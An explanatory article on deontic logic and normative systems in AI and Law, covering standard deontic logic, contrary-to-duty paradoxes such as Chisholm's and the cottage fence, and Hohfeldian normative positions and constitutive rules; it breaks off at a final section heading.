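# Normative Systems and Deontic Logic in AI and Law

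## What is a normative system, and why did AI and Law researchers turn to deontic logic?

A normative system is a set of norms together with the agents or system they govern, whose behaviour may depart from what the norms require. Examples are a tax code and its taxpayers, or a computer network's access rules and its users. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern form in a 1951 paper. Since the late 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law ("AI and Law") have used it to write down rules that people and machines can break. The need for it was disputed from the beginning, and the dispute is only partly settled.

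### One library, four rules

The stock example in this literature is a small set of rules, the library regulations of Imperial College London, which Andrew Jones, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, and Marek Sergot, a computer scientist at Imperial, used in 1992. *A Method for the Development of Legal Knowledge Systems* (Visser, van Kralingen and Bench-Capon, 1997) reuses four articles from the regulations. Borrowers must complete a separate form for each volume. They should return books by the date due. They must not exceed their allowance, which is 6 books for undergraduates, 10 for postgraduates and 20 for academic staff. The library will not issue books to borrowers who have books overdue.

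Suppose an undergraduate has a book due on Friday and still has it on Saturday. A prediction that the student would return it by Friday would have been wrong. The rule on due dates, however, applied to the student and is still valid even though the student broke it.

Visser and colleagues adopt von Wright's definition, under which a norm states that something ought to, ought not to, may or can be done. "Ought" expresses an obligation and "ought not" a prohibition. "May" expresses a permission. For example, an undergraduate with four books out may borrow a fifth but does not have to. "Can" expresses competence, the power to bring about a legal result such as a contract, which has its own literature.

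The fourth article introduces the idea of a defeasible rule, whose conclusion can be withdrawn because a stronger contrary rule applies. The student with four books may borrow a fifth because the allowance is six. But if one of the four is overdue, the library will not issue another, so it no longer follows that the student may borrow. Ordinary deductive logic cannot represent such a rule, because an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Logicians call a logic non-monotonic if an extra premise can do so.

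Exceptions are easily confused with violations. If the librarian extends a loan from Friday to Monday, the Friday deadline no longer applies, and a student who keeps the book over the weekend has done nothing wrong. A student who just forgets to return the book has broken a deadline that still applies. A formalism that treats every unreturned book as an exception cannot represent this violation.

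Even four sentences can be interpreted in different ways. Visser and colleagues point out that the article on allowances may contain two norms, one forbidding the borrower to exceed the allowance and one forbidding the librarian to issue a book to a borrower who has reached it. If an undergraduate leaves with a seventh book, who has done wrong depends on how the article is read.

The term "normative system" has had several meanings. Logrippo, in *Normative Systems*, notes that the well-known book of the same title by Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin loosely defines norms as statements that relate cases to solutions. Jones and Sergot's concept also includes the agents, who may disobey the norms. At a suitable level of abstraction, they regard law, computer systems and many other organisations as normative systems.

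### Standard deontic logic

The basic textbook system is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It puts an operator O, read "it is obligatory that", in front of a sentence A. Logicians call the different ways things could be possible worlds. In some of these, the ideal worlds, everything is as the norms require. OA is true when A holds in every ideal world. PA, "A is permitted", is true when A holds in at least one ideal world. Permission can therefore be defined in terms of obligation, since PA is equivalent to ¬O¬A, "it is not obligatory that not A".

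Bench-Capon and colleagues (2012), in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*, identify SDL with the modal logic KD, which gets its name from two principles:

- K: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it ought to be that A brings B with it, and A ought to be the case, then B ought to be the case. The student ought to return the book by Friday. In every ideal world a student who returns the book by Friday visits the library by Friday. So the student ought to visit the library by Friday.
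- D: OA → PA, or equivalently ¬(OA ∧ O¬A). Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so nobody can have an obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it. The principle holds because SDL assumes that there is always at least one ideal world.

SDL also has a rule that every logical truth is obligatory. This follows from the definition, since a logical truth holds in all worlds, including the ideal ones.

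SDL does not have the principle OA → A, although the ordinary logic of necessity has the matching principle. Bench-Capon (1989), in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems*, explains the difference with everyday uses of "must". "Two plus two must equal four" implies that two plus two equals four, but "you must register the birth of a child" does not imply that anybody has registered one. Similarly, when a library book is overdue, "the student ought to have returned the book" and "the student did not return it" are both true. The two statements are consistent in SDL, which is its main attraction for someone trying to represent law.

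SDL also has well-known defects. A → (A ∨ B) is a logical truth, so it is obligatory, and K then gives OA → O(A ∨ B). This means that if the student ought to return the book, the student ought to return it or burn it. The Danish jurist Alf Ross raised a puzzle of this kind in the 1940s. Principle D is awkward for law because real rules conflict. If the library tells a lecturer to return a book today and the department tells the lecturer to keep it until the exam, the two instructions cannot both be obligations in SDL. SDL also handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly, which are obligations that apply when somebody has violated another obligation.

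### Did legal programs need it?

The best-known early legal program had no deontic operators. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe how they turned a large part of the 1981 Act into rules for the programming language Prolog. Each rule has one conclusion and any number of conditions. Their first approximation to section 1(1) makes a person a British citizen if that person was born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the Act came into force, to a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the country. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The complete Act came to about 500 rules, and a demonstration system ran about 150 of them on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

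They could manage without O and P because most of the Act consists of definitions. Section 1(1) provides that a person born in the right circumstances "shall be a British citizen", but this "shall" fixes a status rather than imposing a duty, so nobody can violate it. Elsewhere the Act does grant a permission, which lets the Secretary of State apply a time limit of six years instead of twelve months in special circumstances. Sergot and colleagues handled it with two ordinary rules, one for the standard case and one with the extra condition that the Secretary of State decides to apply the longer limit. These rules are enough to work out whether an applicant is a citizen, but not to check whether the Secretary of State acted lawfully. The parts they left untranslated include the offences, which deal with people who break rules.

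Other researchers thought that a legal program without deontic logic was close to a contradiction in terms. Bench-Capon reports that Richard Susskind wrote in 1987 that the need for it "would seem beyond dispute", because so much of the law is expressed in words like "must", "ought" and "may". Thorne McCarty, who had built TAXMAN, an early program for corporate tax law, had already designed a deontic logic for legal expert systems. Bench-Capon put the Imperial College group on the opposing side, citing a 1985 paper by Sergot.

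Bench-Capon tried to settle the matter by asking who would use the system. The British social security department had a program that told people what retirement pension to expect. It handled more than 300,000 cases a year using only propositional logic, and it paid back its development cost in under a year. A clerk who uses such a program cannot change the law and should not depart from it, so the clerk can treat what the law requires as fact. A senior judge facing an unclear case, however, has to decide what the law ought to be. General legal principles may conflict, and treating them all as binding would then produce a contradiction. Bench-Capon argued that deontic reasoning becomes critical in such cases.

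In their 1992 reply, Jones and Sergot used a different test for when deontic logic is needed. They thought that much of the confusion came from focusing on the surface wording of statutes, so they could not use Susskind's argument from vocabulary. *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (Jones and Sergot, 1995), a later version that also covers the specification of computer systems, keeps the central claim that deontic logic "in some form or other" deserves serious attention whenever a representation has to distinguish how things should be from how they are. Sergot had now argued on both sides, but the two positions are compatible because a program that works out citizenship never has to represent somebody failing to do what they should.

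Jones and Sergot draw the line in a better place than Bench-Capon. His test is whether a case is routine, but an overdue library book is a very routine case and still a violation. In the style of the nationality program, the article on due dates would read something like "a borrower returns a book by the date due if the borrower has borrowed it". Given Friday's loan record, the program would then derive that the student returned the book on time, which is false.

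A programmer can get round this problem by defining breach directly, which weakens the case for deontic logic proper: a borrower is in breach if the borrower took out the book, the date has passed and the book is not back. The system of Visser and colleagues works in roughly this way. It stores each norm in a frame with a slot for "ought", "ought not", "may" or "can", compares the frames with the facts of a case, and lists the norms breached and who breached them. It keeps "ought" and "is" apart, but none of these steps derives one obligation from another. Jones and Sergot's claim therefore depends heavily on the words "in some form or other". Since labels are enough for spotting violations, the case for a full logic has to come from tasks in which new obligations follow from old ones.

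Herrestad offered such a case at the 1991 AI and Law conference, with norms that prescribe compensation for a violation. Guido Governatori, who wrote the commentary on that paper in *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers*, takes the case to show that neither a non-deontic encoding nor SDL is adequate for such norms. For example, when a user asks about a situation that has not occurred, the knowledge base returns an unlimited number of wrong answers. This happens because classical logic counts an "if–then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, so any duty seems to follow from a breach that never happened. Governatori gives the example of contracts, which typically say both what each party must do and what the party owes if it fails to do it. Governatori also complains that several later systems for regulatory compliance and electronic contracts went back to non-deontic or basic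 deontic methods despite these problems.

Deciding from agreed facts whether someone is a citizen or is entitled to a pension or benefit therefore requires no deontic logic. Monitoring a contract, checking a firm's compliance, or specifying a computer system whose users may misbehave requires at least a distinction between what ought to be and what is. Checking whether a draft regulation imposes conflicting duties, or working out what someone in breach must do next, requires inference among obligations.

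Much legal reasoning lies outside deontic logic. In *Introducing the Logic and Law Corner*, Bench-Capon and Prakken (2007) distinguish three roles for logic in law: representing the law, modelling how people reason with it, and modelling the procedures by which they argue. They assign deontic logic to representation, where it clarifies "may", "must" and "shall" and sets out exactly how the law regulates a given person's action. Representation also has to handle exceptions and conflicts between regulations, which led researchers to non-monotonic logic. Bench-Capon and Prakken think legal conflicts arise more often from rival interpretations of a norm than from competing norms, and for disputes over interpretation they turn to precedent, argument and the purposes of the law. In 1989 the work of Bench-Capon's senior judge seemed to need deontic reasoning most, but it now falls largely under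 modelling how people reason with the law.

### Two conferences and the people they share

The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) first met in Boston in 1987. Deontic logicians began their own workshop series, DEON, in Amsterdam in 1991. DEON 2008's *Publications* page lists the meetings that followed every two or three years, from Oslo in 1994 to Utrecht in 2006. Jones and Sergot edited the Oslo proceedings, and the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law published them.

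The same names recur in both the ICAIL and DEON conference series. According to Linköping University's list of his papers, *Sergot, Marek*, Sergot presented a system for assembling contracts at ICAIL in 1995 and published "Contrary-to-duty Obligations" with Henry Prakken the next year. That paper appeared in the volume of the journal *Studia Logica* that carried selected work from DEON 1994. *Past ICAILs*, from the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, lists Jones as a conference chair in Oslo in 1999 and Prakken as programme chair in 2001.

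Topics from deontic logic also appeared at ICAIL. In 1995 Herrestad and Christen Krogh analysed directed obligations there, which one party owes to another. SDL's O cannot express these, because OA means only that A ought to be the case, while a contract is mostly about who owes what to whom. In 2017 Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre published an ICAIL paper on the "pragmatic oddity", a puzzle about broken duties, and both were still on the DEON programme in 2025.

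In 2025 the two conferences met within two weeks of each other, ICAIL in Chicago from 16 to 20 June and DEON in Vienna from 1 to 3 July. Rankdblp, a site that aggregates conference listings, gives 73 papers for ICAIL. Five are plainly deontic going by their titles:

- "Judicial Permission", by Governatori and Antonino Rotolo
- "Judicial Discretion as Normative Reasoning", by Josephine Dik and Réka Markovich
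- "Legal Explanation in Defeasible Deontic Logic via LegalRuleML", by Governatori and Monica Palmirani
- "Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning", by Rotolo, Cecilia Di Florio and Governatori
- "Logical Modalities within the European AI Act", by Lara Lawniczak and Christoph Benzmüller

That is about 7% of the programme. About 27 titles, or 37%, mention language models, generative AI or related techniques such as prompting. Counting titles is crude, and it misses papers like the one on extracting obligations from EU regulations, which has a deontic subject but a different method. Still, the difference is too large for a few borderline cases to matter.

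At DEON the proportions are reversed. dblp's *17th DEON 2025* (2025) lists 20 full papers. Many are on the semantics of obligation and permission, and three are on reinforcement learning, reflecting the meeting's theme of Normative AI. Governatori, Rotolo, Dik and Markovich appear here as well. Dik and Markovich presented work on judicial discretion at both conferences, and in their DEON abstract they ask what happens when judges err.

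ICAIL was held every two years until the association's executive committee made it annual, starting in 2025. The 2026 meeting, at Singapore Management University from 8 to 12 June, was the first in Asia. The Association for Logic Programming's *CFP*, a copy of the call for papers, lists deontic logics among the formal models of legal reasoning, with separate entries for norm-governed systems and for normative reasoning by autonomous agents. The SMU Centre for Digital Law's summary, *21st International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL 2026)* (2026), reports more than 250 participants and lists legal reasoning, AI governance, explainability, legal data science and generative AI among the week's topics, but does not mention deontic logic.

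Ken Satoh's keynote, however, presented a design in which a language model extracts the rules and facts from legal text and Prolog does the reasoning. The language model would do the translation that Sadri did by hand in the summer of 1983.

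## What ought to be done after a duty has been broken?

Many rules apply only when someone has broken another rule. A borrower who keeps a library book past the due date must pay a fine, and someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise. These are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and standard deontic logic (SDL) handles them badly.

### Chisholm's paradox

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the problem in 1963. Kowalski and Satoh's *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* gives his example as four sentences about a man called Jones. Here g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

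- Jones ought to go: Og.
- It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
- Jones does not go: ¬g.

The sentences sound consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In SDL, however, they lead to a contradiction:

1. Og and O(g → t) give Ot by principle K. Jones ought to tell the neighbours.
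2. ¬g and ¬g → O¬t give O¬t by ordinary logic. Jones ought not to tell them.
3. Principle D rules out having Ot and O¬t together.

Writing the two conditional sentences in the same form removes the contradiction, but it makes one of the four sentences redundant. If O(g → t) becomes g → Ot, it follows from ¬g alone, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. "If Jones goes, he ought to burn their house down" would also follow. If instead ¬g → O¬t becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, because Jones goes in every ideal world and "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" is trivially true in all of them.

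Giving up principle D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that the two clashing duties still follow, although nothing in the story suggests that Jones faces a dilemma. Worse, if the rest of SDL stays in place, a single clash makes everything obligatory, because duties can clash only where there are no ideal worlds, and any sentence then holds in "every" ideal world. Piazza and Sabatini's *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (December 2025) still lists contrary-to-duty obligations among the well-documented limitations of standard deontic logics.

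### The cottage and its fence

Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot think standard deontic logic (SDL) fails because it only sorts worlds into ideal and non-ideal, when some bad worlds are better than others. *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* uses the example of a holiday cottage's regulations. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If there is a fence, SDL implies that there ought to be a white fence. Since a white fence is a fence, it follows that there ought to be a fence, which contradicts the first rule.

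Their starting point is a kind of logic that Bengt Hansson and David Lewis developed around 1970, which ranks worlds from better to worse. It has an operator with two places, O(B/A), read "given A, it ought to be that B". O(B/A) is true when the best worlds in which A holds are all worlds in which B holds. For the cottage, three worlds are enough:

| World | Rank | "There must be no fence" | "A fence must be white" |
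|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | Best | Kept | Does not apply |
| White fence | Middle | Broken | Kept |
| Fence of another colour | Worst | Broken | Broken |

O(¬fence/no condition) holds because the best of all three worlds has no fence. The condition in O(white/fence) excludes the world without a fence. The better of the two remaining worlds has a white fence, so this obligation holds as well. The two obligations are consistent because they are about the best members of different sets of worlds.

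Some logicians had hoped to solve the problem instead by considering when each duty applies. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you don't turn up. On Saturday it is too late to keep the promise, so a duty to apologise can replace the duty to help, and the two never hold at once. This does not work for the cottage, because a fence breaks the first rule for as long as it stands, and the rule about its colour applies during the same period. James Forrester's "gentle murderer" example has the same structure. One ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently, so a gentle killing breaks the first duty and fulfils the second at the same time.

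Prakken and Sergot add that bringing time into the logic leaves a gap even in the cases it seems to handle. Suppose someone has to go to a neighbour's birthday party and, later, pay their taxes. If they miss the party, the best futures still open to them are no longer the ones that were best before. The duty to pay taxes should remain, but a bare temporal logic does not guarantee that they pay in these new best futures.

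Prakken and Sergot argue that the second rule is not an exception to the first, so "a fence must be white" does not override "no fence" once a fence is up. They contrast this with a third regulation, which is an exception: if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong, because the ban does not apply there. An inland owner who puts up a white fence has obeyed the colour rule but has still broken the ban, and must pay any fine for breaking it. A logic in which the colour rule overrides the ban cannot represent that fine.

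### Difficulties for the ranking

An inland owner with a fence might expect to conclude unconditionally that it ought to be white. This inference is called factual detachment. It goes from O(white/fence) and the fact that there is a fence to O(white). It fails on the ranking account because an unconditional obligation depends on the best of all worlds, and those have no fence. In *Why be Afraid of Identity*, Parent considers a deontic logic with no detachment at all to be of little practical use, since an agent could never conclude from its rules what to do.

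Prakken and Sergot allow a weaker step, strong factual detachment. If the fence is unavoidable, meaning that every world still open has one, O(white) follows. While the owner can still take the fence down, the rule about colour stays conditional. José Carmo and Andrew Jones object that the duty to have a white fence then arises too late, because the owner no longer has a duty to have no fence once the fence is unavoidable. Parent replies that this is what one should expect when the fence really is unavoidable.

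The reply works for a promise whose day has passed, but many people who break a duty could still comply and won't. For them the ranking gives "take the fence down" and "if there is a fence, it should be white", which is sensible advice. But a program that has to issue a single instruction must treat the owner's refusal as either fixed or open to change, and the ranking does not determine which.

The ranking also makes O(fence/fence) true, meaning that given a fence, there ought to be a fence, because the best worlds with a fence are worlds with a fence. This sounds as if breaking the ban created a duty to break it. Prakken and Sergot answer that it is harmless because factual detachment fails, so a fence produces a duty to have one only if it is unavoidable. Carmo and Jones find even that unacceptable, since they think a genuine obligation must be possible to violate. Parent accepts that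 O(fence/fence) sounds odd, but explains this by how people use "ought" in conversation. Saying that something ought to be so normally suggests, but does not logically imply, that it might not be.

Prakken and Sergot themselves raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose the cottage regulations read: there must be no dog; if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign; there must be no sign. No exceptions apply. Anyone with a dog cannot obey both rules about signs, so the regulations look inconsistent. The ranking does not show this, because all three obligations come out true when the best worlds have neither dog nor sign and the best worlds with a dog have a sign. This is a real failure, since finding conflicts in draft regulations is one of the jobs that seemed to need deontic logic.

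A principle for carrying duties over into bad worlds is missing. The duty to have no sign should still count when there is a dog, while the duty to have no dog cannot be fulfilled there. Prakken and Sergot tried to require that bad worlds resemble the ideal ones as closely as possible. They concluded that standard methods of building models could not do this, and sketched a non-monotonic alternative.

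### The pragmatic oddity

Even a consistent formalisation can give a strange result. One example has three premises: you ought to keep your promise (Ok), if you do not keep it you ought to apologise (¬k → Oa), and you do not keep it (¬k). SDL derives Oa from the last two. Ok and Oa together mean that you both keep the promise and apologise in every ideal world. So O(k ∧ a) follows, meaning that you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. Prakken and Sergot named this the pragmatic oddity.

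Dropping axiom D does not remove the problem, since the derivation never uses D. The ranking account avoids the problem because the duty to apologise stays conditional until it is too late to keep the promise, and by then the duty to keep the promise no longer holds.

### Carmo and Jones: ideal and actual obligations

Carmo and Jones, who published the first version of their logic in 1997, wanted to detach the second duty without waiting for the first to lapse. They distinguish what is fixed given people's decisions from what would be fixed whatever they decided, and use a different kind of obligation for each. Suppose you have decided not to help your friend on Friday, although you still could. Ideally, you ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but given your decision, you actually ought to apologise. The two "oughts" are different operators, so they neither contradict each other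 nor combine into the pragmatic oddity.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" seems to mean the same thing in both statements, and that it is unclear which of them should guide your action, since you cannot follow both.

The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen found a more technical problem in the conditions that determine what is obligatory in a given context. *Models of the Chisholm set* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2016), originally a student term paper from 1996, gives the first counterexample. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) traces the problem mainly to two conditions. Condition 5(e) keeps a duty in force in any narrower context where it can still be fulfilled. Condition 5(d) turns a duty in a narrow context into a conditional duty in a wider one.

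Both sound reasonable, but the library book example shows their combined effect. Suppose a student can return the book, keep it or burn it, and ought to return it.

1. Narrow the options to returning and keeping. By 5(e), the student still ought to return the book.
2. Add burning back in. By 5(d), the student ought to return the book if the choice is between returning and keeping it. With three options, that amounts to "return it or burn it".
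3. Now suppose the student does not return it, which leaves keeping and burning. It is still possible to fulfil "return it or burn it", so by 5(e) it remains a duty. The student ought to burn the book.

In SDL, Ross's "return it or burn it" was an irritating consequence with no practical effect. Here it creates a duty to burn the book as soon as the student breaks the original duty. Swapping "keep" and "burn" in the argument gives a duty to keep the book as well. One violation therefore makes anything still possible obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion.

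Carmo and Jones had seen that the combination might cause problems, but kept the conditions in their 2013 version. They changed the system in *Carmo and Jones’ logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, proved that a limited explosion remains. The example is an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C. In each case it ought to be "A or C", and the 2022 conditions imply that the same holds when the grade is anywhere from A to D. If the student misses the A, "A or C" is still possible, so 5(e) keeps that obligation in force. The student therefore ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

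The same paper proves that the strongest 1997 version has almost no models. With finitely many worlds, its obligations can at most require people to avoid a single world. That version cannot represent the ban on fences, because there are at least two ways to break the ban, with a white fence or with a fence of another color. Kjos-Hanssen checked all these results in the proof assistant Lean.

The ranking account handles the exam correctly, since the best of B, C and D is B. It does so because it lacks 5(e), but for the same reason it misses the conflict over the dog and the sign. Neither system selects the right duties to carry into the bad worlds, since carrying over too few hides real conflicts and carrying over all of them creates false duties.

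### Chains of reparation

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo work on the rules themselves instead of ranking worlds. Their paper *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations* introduces a connective ⊗, where A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and that B is the reparation if A does not happen. Their proof rules join a duty and its contrary-to-duty obligation into one norm, so the cottage regulations become "no fence ⊗ white fence". Having no fence is then ideal, a white fence is sub-ideal, and any other fence is non-ideal because it leaves the breach unrepaired. Chains can be longer, as when a contract sets a penalty for late delivery and interest for late payment of the penalty.

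The ⊗ operator also gives the right result for Chisholm's example. Jones's duty to go and his duty not to tell the neighbours if he does not go combine into "go ⊗ do not tell". If he stays at home, telling them would be non-ideal and not telling them sub-ideal, so he ought not to tell them. The duty to go remains in force, and Jones has broken it.

However, this early version has a very restricted language. It has no "and" or "or", so it cannot directly express an order to buy another cake or apologise, which is Governatori and Rotolo's own example of alternative reparations. Its definition of what ought to be done also does not rank compliance above repair. Given "no fence ⊗ white fence" and no facts about the cottage, having no fence and having a white one both count as acceptable outcomes. Governatori and Rotolo acknowledge that the system would need some measure of the degree of violation.

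In *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori and Rotolo (2019) accept that the duty to keep a promise and the duty to apologise for breaking it can both be in force, but they object to joining them into a single duty, which nobody could fulfil. Following a suggestion by Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre, they allow a joint duty, O(a ∧ b), only if neither duty depends on a violation of the other. The program tests this by the order of steps in a proof. To derive the duty to apologise, it must first have established that you broke the promise, so it may not join the two duties. If a separate rule required an apology anyway, the program could derive that duty before it used the breach, and the joint duty would be allowed.

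This fix is much simpler than using two kinds of "ought", and it also catches cases where the violation leads to the second duty through several intermediate steps. But it only blocks the combination, so the duty to keep the promise still holds after Friday, when nobody can keep it any more. The paper also leaves the algorithms for later work and gives only a first estimate that the extra computation would be manageable.

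### Obligations as goals and constraints

Kowalski and Satoh write their rules without a deontic operator. Robert Kowalski co-wrote the nationality program, and their method extends the kind of logic programming used there. The programmer supplies a description of the world, a set of goals and the assumptions that the program may make, such as which actions people take. The program looks for assumptions that satisfy all the goals, and a separate ranking determines which solutions are best.

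The goals are strict, so a duty that people can break has to include the alternative to complying. The rule on overdue books becomes "anyone who has an overdue book is liable to a fine". For the gentle murderer, the goal is that any killing is gentle, and solutions without a killing rank higher, so in the best solution nobody kills. If the programmer adds the fact that Smith kills Jones, then in the best remaining solution Smith does it gently.

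Keeping the ranking outside the logic is practical because a program that runs out of time can return the best solution it has found so far. But Kowalski and Satoh count something as obligatory if it is true in all the best solutions, and this definition can give wrong results. Once the program is given the fact that Jones has not gone to his neighbours, it correctly derives O¬t (Jones ought not to tell them he is coming), but it also derives O¬g (Jones ought not to go). The same error arises in the fence example, where the presence of a fence implies that there ought to be one.

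They answer that programs should try to satisfy goals instead of listing the logical consequences of obligations. Jones has already stayed at home, so the program does not need to bring that about. This answer suits a program choosing its next action better than a lawyer asking what Jones was supposed to do. A second version of their encoding helps the lawyer somewhat by attaching a sanction to each duty, so the solution records that Jones has incurred one.

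*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming, in which a program computes every state of affairs that fits a set of rules and constraints. An obligation becomes a constraint that excludes any state in which it is broken. To allow for violations, the programmer adds a condition that switches the constraint off. Given the fact that Jones does not go, the program drops the duty to go, leaving only the state in which he stays at home and does not tell the neighbours. The code runs on an existing system and also gives the expected answer for the example of a dog and its warning sign.

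Gupta and colleagues think a person would drop an obligation once it had been broken, but Prakken and Sergot warned against doing this. Gupta and colleagues' paper also has an example in which one should not eat with one's fingers but must do so when served asparagus. Eating asparagus by hand is an exception to the rule, not a violation of it. Yet the code for this example has the same form as the code for Jones's duty to go, which Jones has violated. If the fence rules were coded this way, the inland owner with a white fence would be treated like the owner by the sea, and neither would owe a fine for having a fence. A programmer can prevent this by naming each failure, as Gupta and colleagues do in a longer example about returning a borrowed car. But then the program distinguishes a breach from an exception only because the programmer has labelled the breach.

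## How can an act create a contract, a bid or a marriage?

When a registrar pronounces a couple married, each of them acquires new rights and duties. Deontic logic can describe those duties once they exist, but it does not explain how the registrar's words created them, or why the same words have no effect when a wedding guest says them.

### Power, permission and ability

The registrar has an institutionalised power, which is a capacity conferred by an institution to create facts such as marriages by a designated act. This differs from permission and from practical ability. If the registrar's employer forbids Sunday weddings but the law does not make them invalid, a registrar who marries a couple on a Sunday has the power but not the permission. The employer may discipline the registrar, but the couple are married. A registrar who has lost their voice has the power but not the practical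 ability. A guest who knows the words can say them, and nobody forbids it, but the couple would not be married because the guest lacks the power.

Legal powers often come with rights. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, gives the example of car owners, who can sell their cars because they own them. Powers also depend on legal capacity, so a minor cannot conclude a marriage contract.

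### Normative positions and the car park

In 1913 the American jurist W. N. Hohfeld sorted legal relations into two groups of four. The first contains right, duty, privilege and the absence of a right. The second, which includes power, is about changing such relations. Stig Kanger later used modal logic to formalise the first group, and Lars Lindahl refined the result. Sergot's *Normative Positions* presents a generalised version that a computer can apply.

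The theory adds an action operator to what is effectively SDL. ExF means that agent x brings it about that F, without specifying how x does this or whether x intends it. The main assumption is that ExF implies F, so if an agent brings it about that F, then F is true.

Let F be "the car is in the car park". An agent a can bring about F, bring about ¬F, or do neither, which Lindahl calls being passive. The rules may permit or forbid each of these, but they must permit at least one, because SDL does not allow them to forbid everything. That leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 positions:

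| What a may do | In other words |
|---|---|
| Bring about F, bring about ¬F, or be passive | a is free to do anything |
| Bring about F or be passive | a may put the car there but not keep it out |
| Bring about ¬F or be passive | a may keep the car out but not put it there |
| Bring about F or bring about ¬F | a must settle the matter, like a judge who has to either imprison or free someone |
| Only bring about F | a has a duty to put the car there: OEaF |
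| Only bring about ¬F | a has a duty to keep the car out: OEa¬F |
| Only be passive | a must stay out of the matter |

Two agents' acts can be paired in nine ways, but two of these are impossible because one agent cannot bring about F while the other brings about ¬F. The remaining seven give Lindahl's 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions, compared with 26 under Kanger's coarser method. Sergot also divides the case where neither agent acts according to whether F holds anyway, which makes eight combinations and 255 positions.

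Sergot's example is a university car park. Administrator a has two cars and may park there. Administrator b has one car, but is in disgrace and banned. There is also a gatekeeper, but the two administrators and three cars alone give 512 combinations of acts and 2⁵¹² − 1 positions, a number with 155 digits. Sergot's program therefore starts with a coarse description and refines it through questions, with each answer limiting which questions are needed next. About a dozen questions settle the position for a's cars and for b's car separately, and about a dozen more settle them in combination. The exact number depends on the answers, since a single prohibition can rule out many combinations.

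Several of these questions have no answer in the original rule:

- May both of a's cars be in the car park at the same time?
- If a's car is there, must a be the one who brought that about?
- May a see to it that b's car is not there?

Whoever writes a rule can answer these questions, or decide that they do not matter, before anyone builds the barrier. Sergot points out that the cars could equally be entries in a computer file, with a program in place of the gatekeeper.

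The method is less reliable when people misread Ex. For example, they can assume that b may not bring it about that a's car is in the car park, and overlook that a and b may be permitted to push it in together. In that case both of them bring it about, so b is permitted to bring it about. Sergot finds this mistake in Lindahl's work, in an example about painting a neighbour's house. The operator also cannot distinguish a gatekeeper who stops b's car at the entrance from one who tows it away, since both see to it that the car is not there. Sergot separates the two cases by also representing the state of affairs before the act, but doubts that anybody could use the extra precision of more elaborate positions, in which one agent controls what another does.

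The theory leaves out power because it lists the positions people can be in, not how an act moves them from one to another. Its operators cannot easily express power either. If PExF ("x may bring about F") meant that x had the power to bring about F, the registrar who is forbidden to work on Sundays would have no power on Sundays. ExF does not work, because it means that x actually brings about F, and people have powers they never use.

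Leaving out power also makes it harder to say to whom somebody owes a duty. David Makinson suggested in 1986 that you owe a duty to whoever has the power to take legal action if you break it. Sergot objects that people can also start hopeless or frivolous lawsuits. The definition would need to require some expectation of success, and it is far from clear how to formalise that.

### Rules that define things

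Jones and Sergot used the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules to analyse power. Regulative rules make something obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, raising a hand counts as making a bid in an auction. The raised hand is a brute fact, which holds whatever the rules are, while the bid is an institutional fact, which exists only because of the rules.

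The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin noted that failing to comply with the two kinds of rule has different results. Someone who breaks a regulative rule may face a sanction, whereas someone who makes a will without the necessary witnesses commits no offence but has not made a valid will.

The jurist Alf Ross explained in 1957 why legal systems have so many institutional terms. Grossi and Jones retell his story of the fictional Noît-cif tribe in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*. Members who eat the chief's food become "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo a purification ceremony. Ross thought that "tû-tû" referred to nothing, and that "claim" and "ownership" worked the same way, linking facts to legal consequences.

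Such links reduce the number of rules that have to be drafted. Suppose there are five ways to acquire something, such as purchase and inheritance, and each has the same eight legal consequences. Connecting each way directly to each consequence takes 5 × 8 = 40 rules. With the concept of "ownership" in between, it takes 13: five rules specify how people become owners, and eight specify what follows from ownership. A sixth way to acquire things would add eight rules to the direct version, but only one to the version with "ownership".

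This explains why the terms are useful but does not show that they are empty, and Grossi and Jones do not endorse that part of Ross's view. In *Synthese*, the legal philosopher Corrado Roversi argues against reducing constitutive rules to regulative rules plus terminology. People inside an institution respond to its underlying purpose, for example when they object to a couple marrying only to get a residence permit. He thinks the reduction cannot explain why their objection is about the purpose of marriage itself.

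### Jones and Sergot's logic

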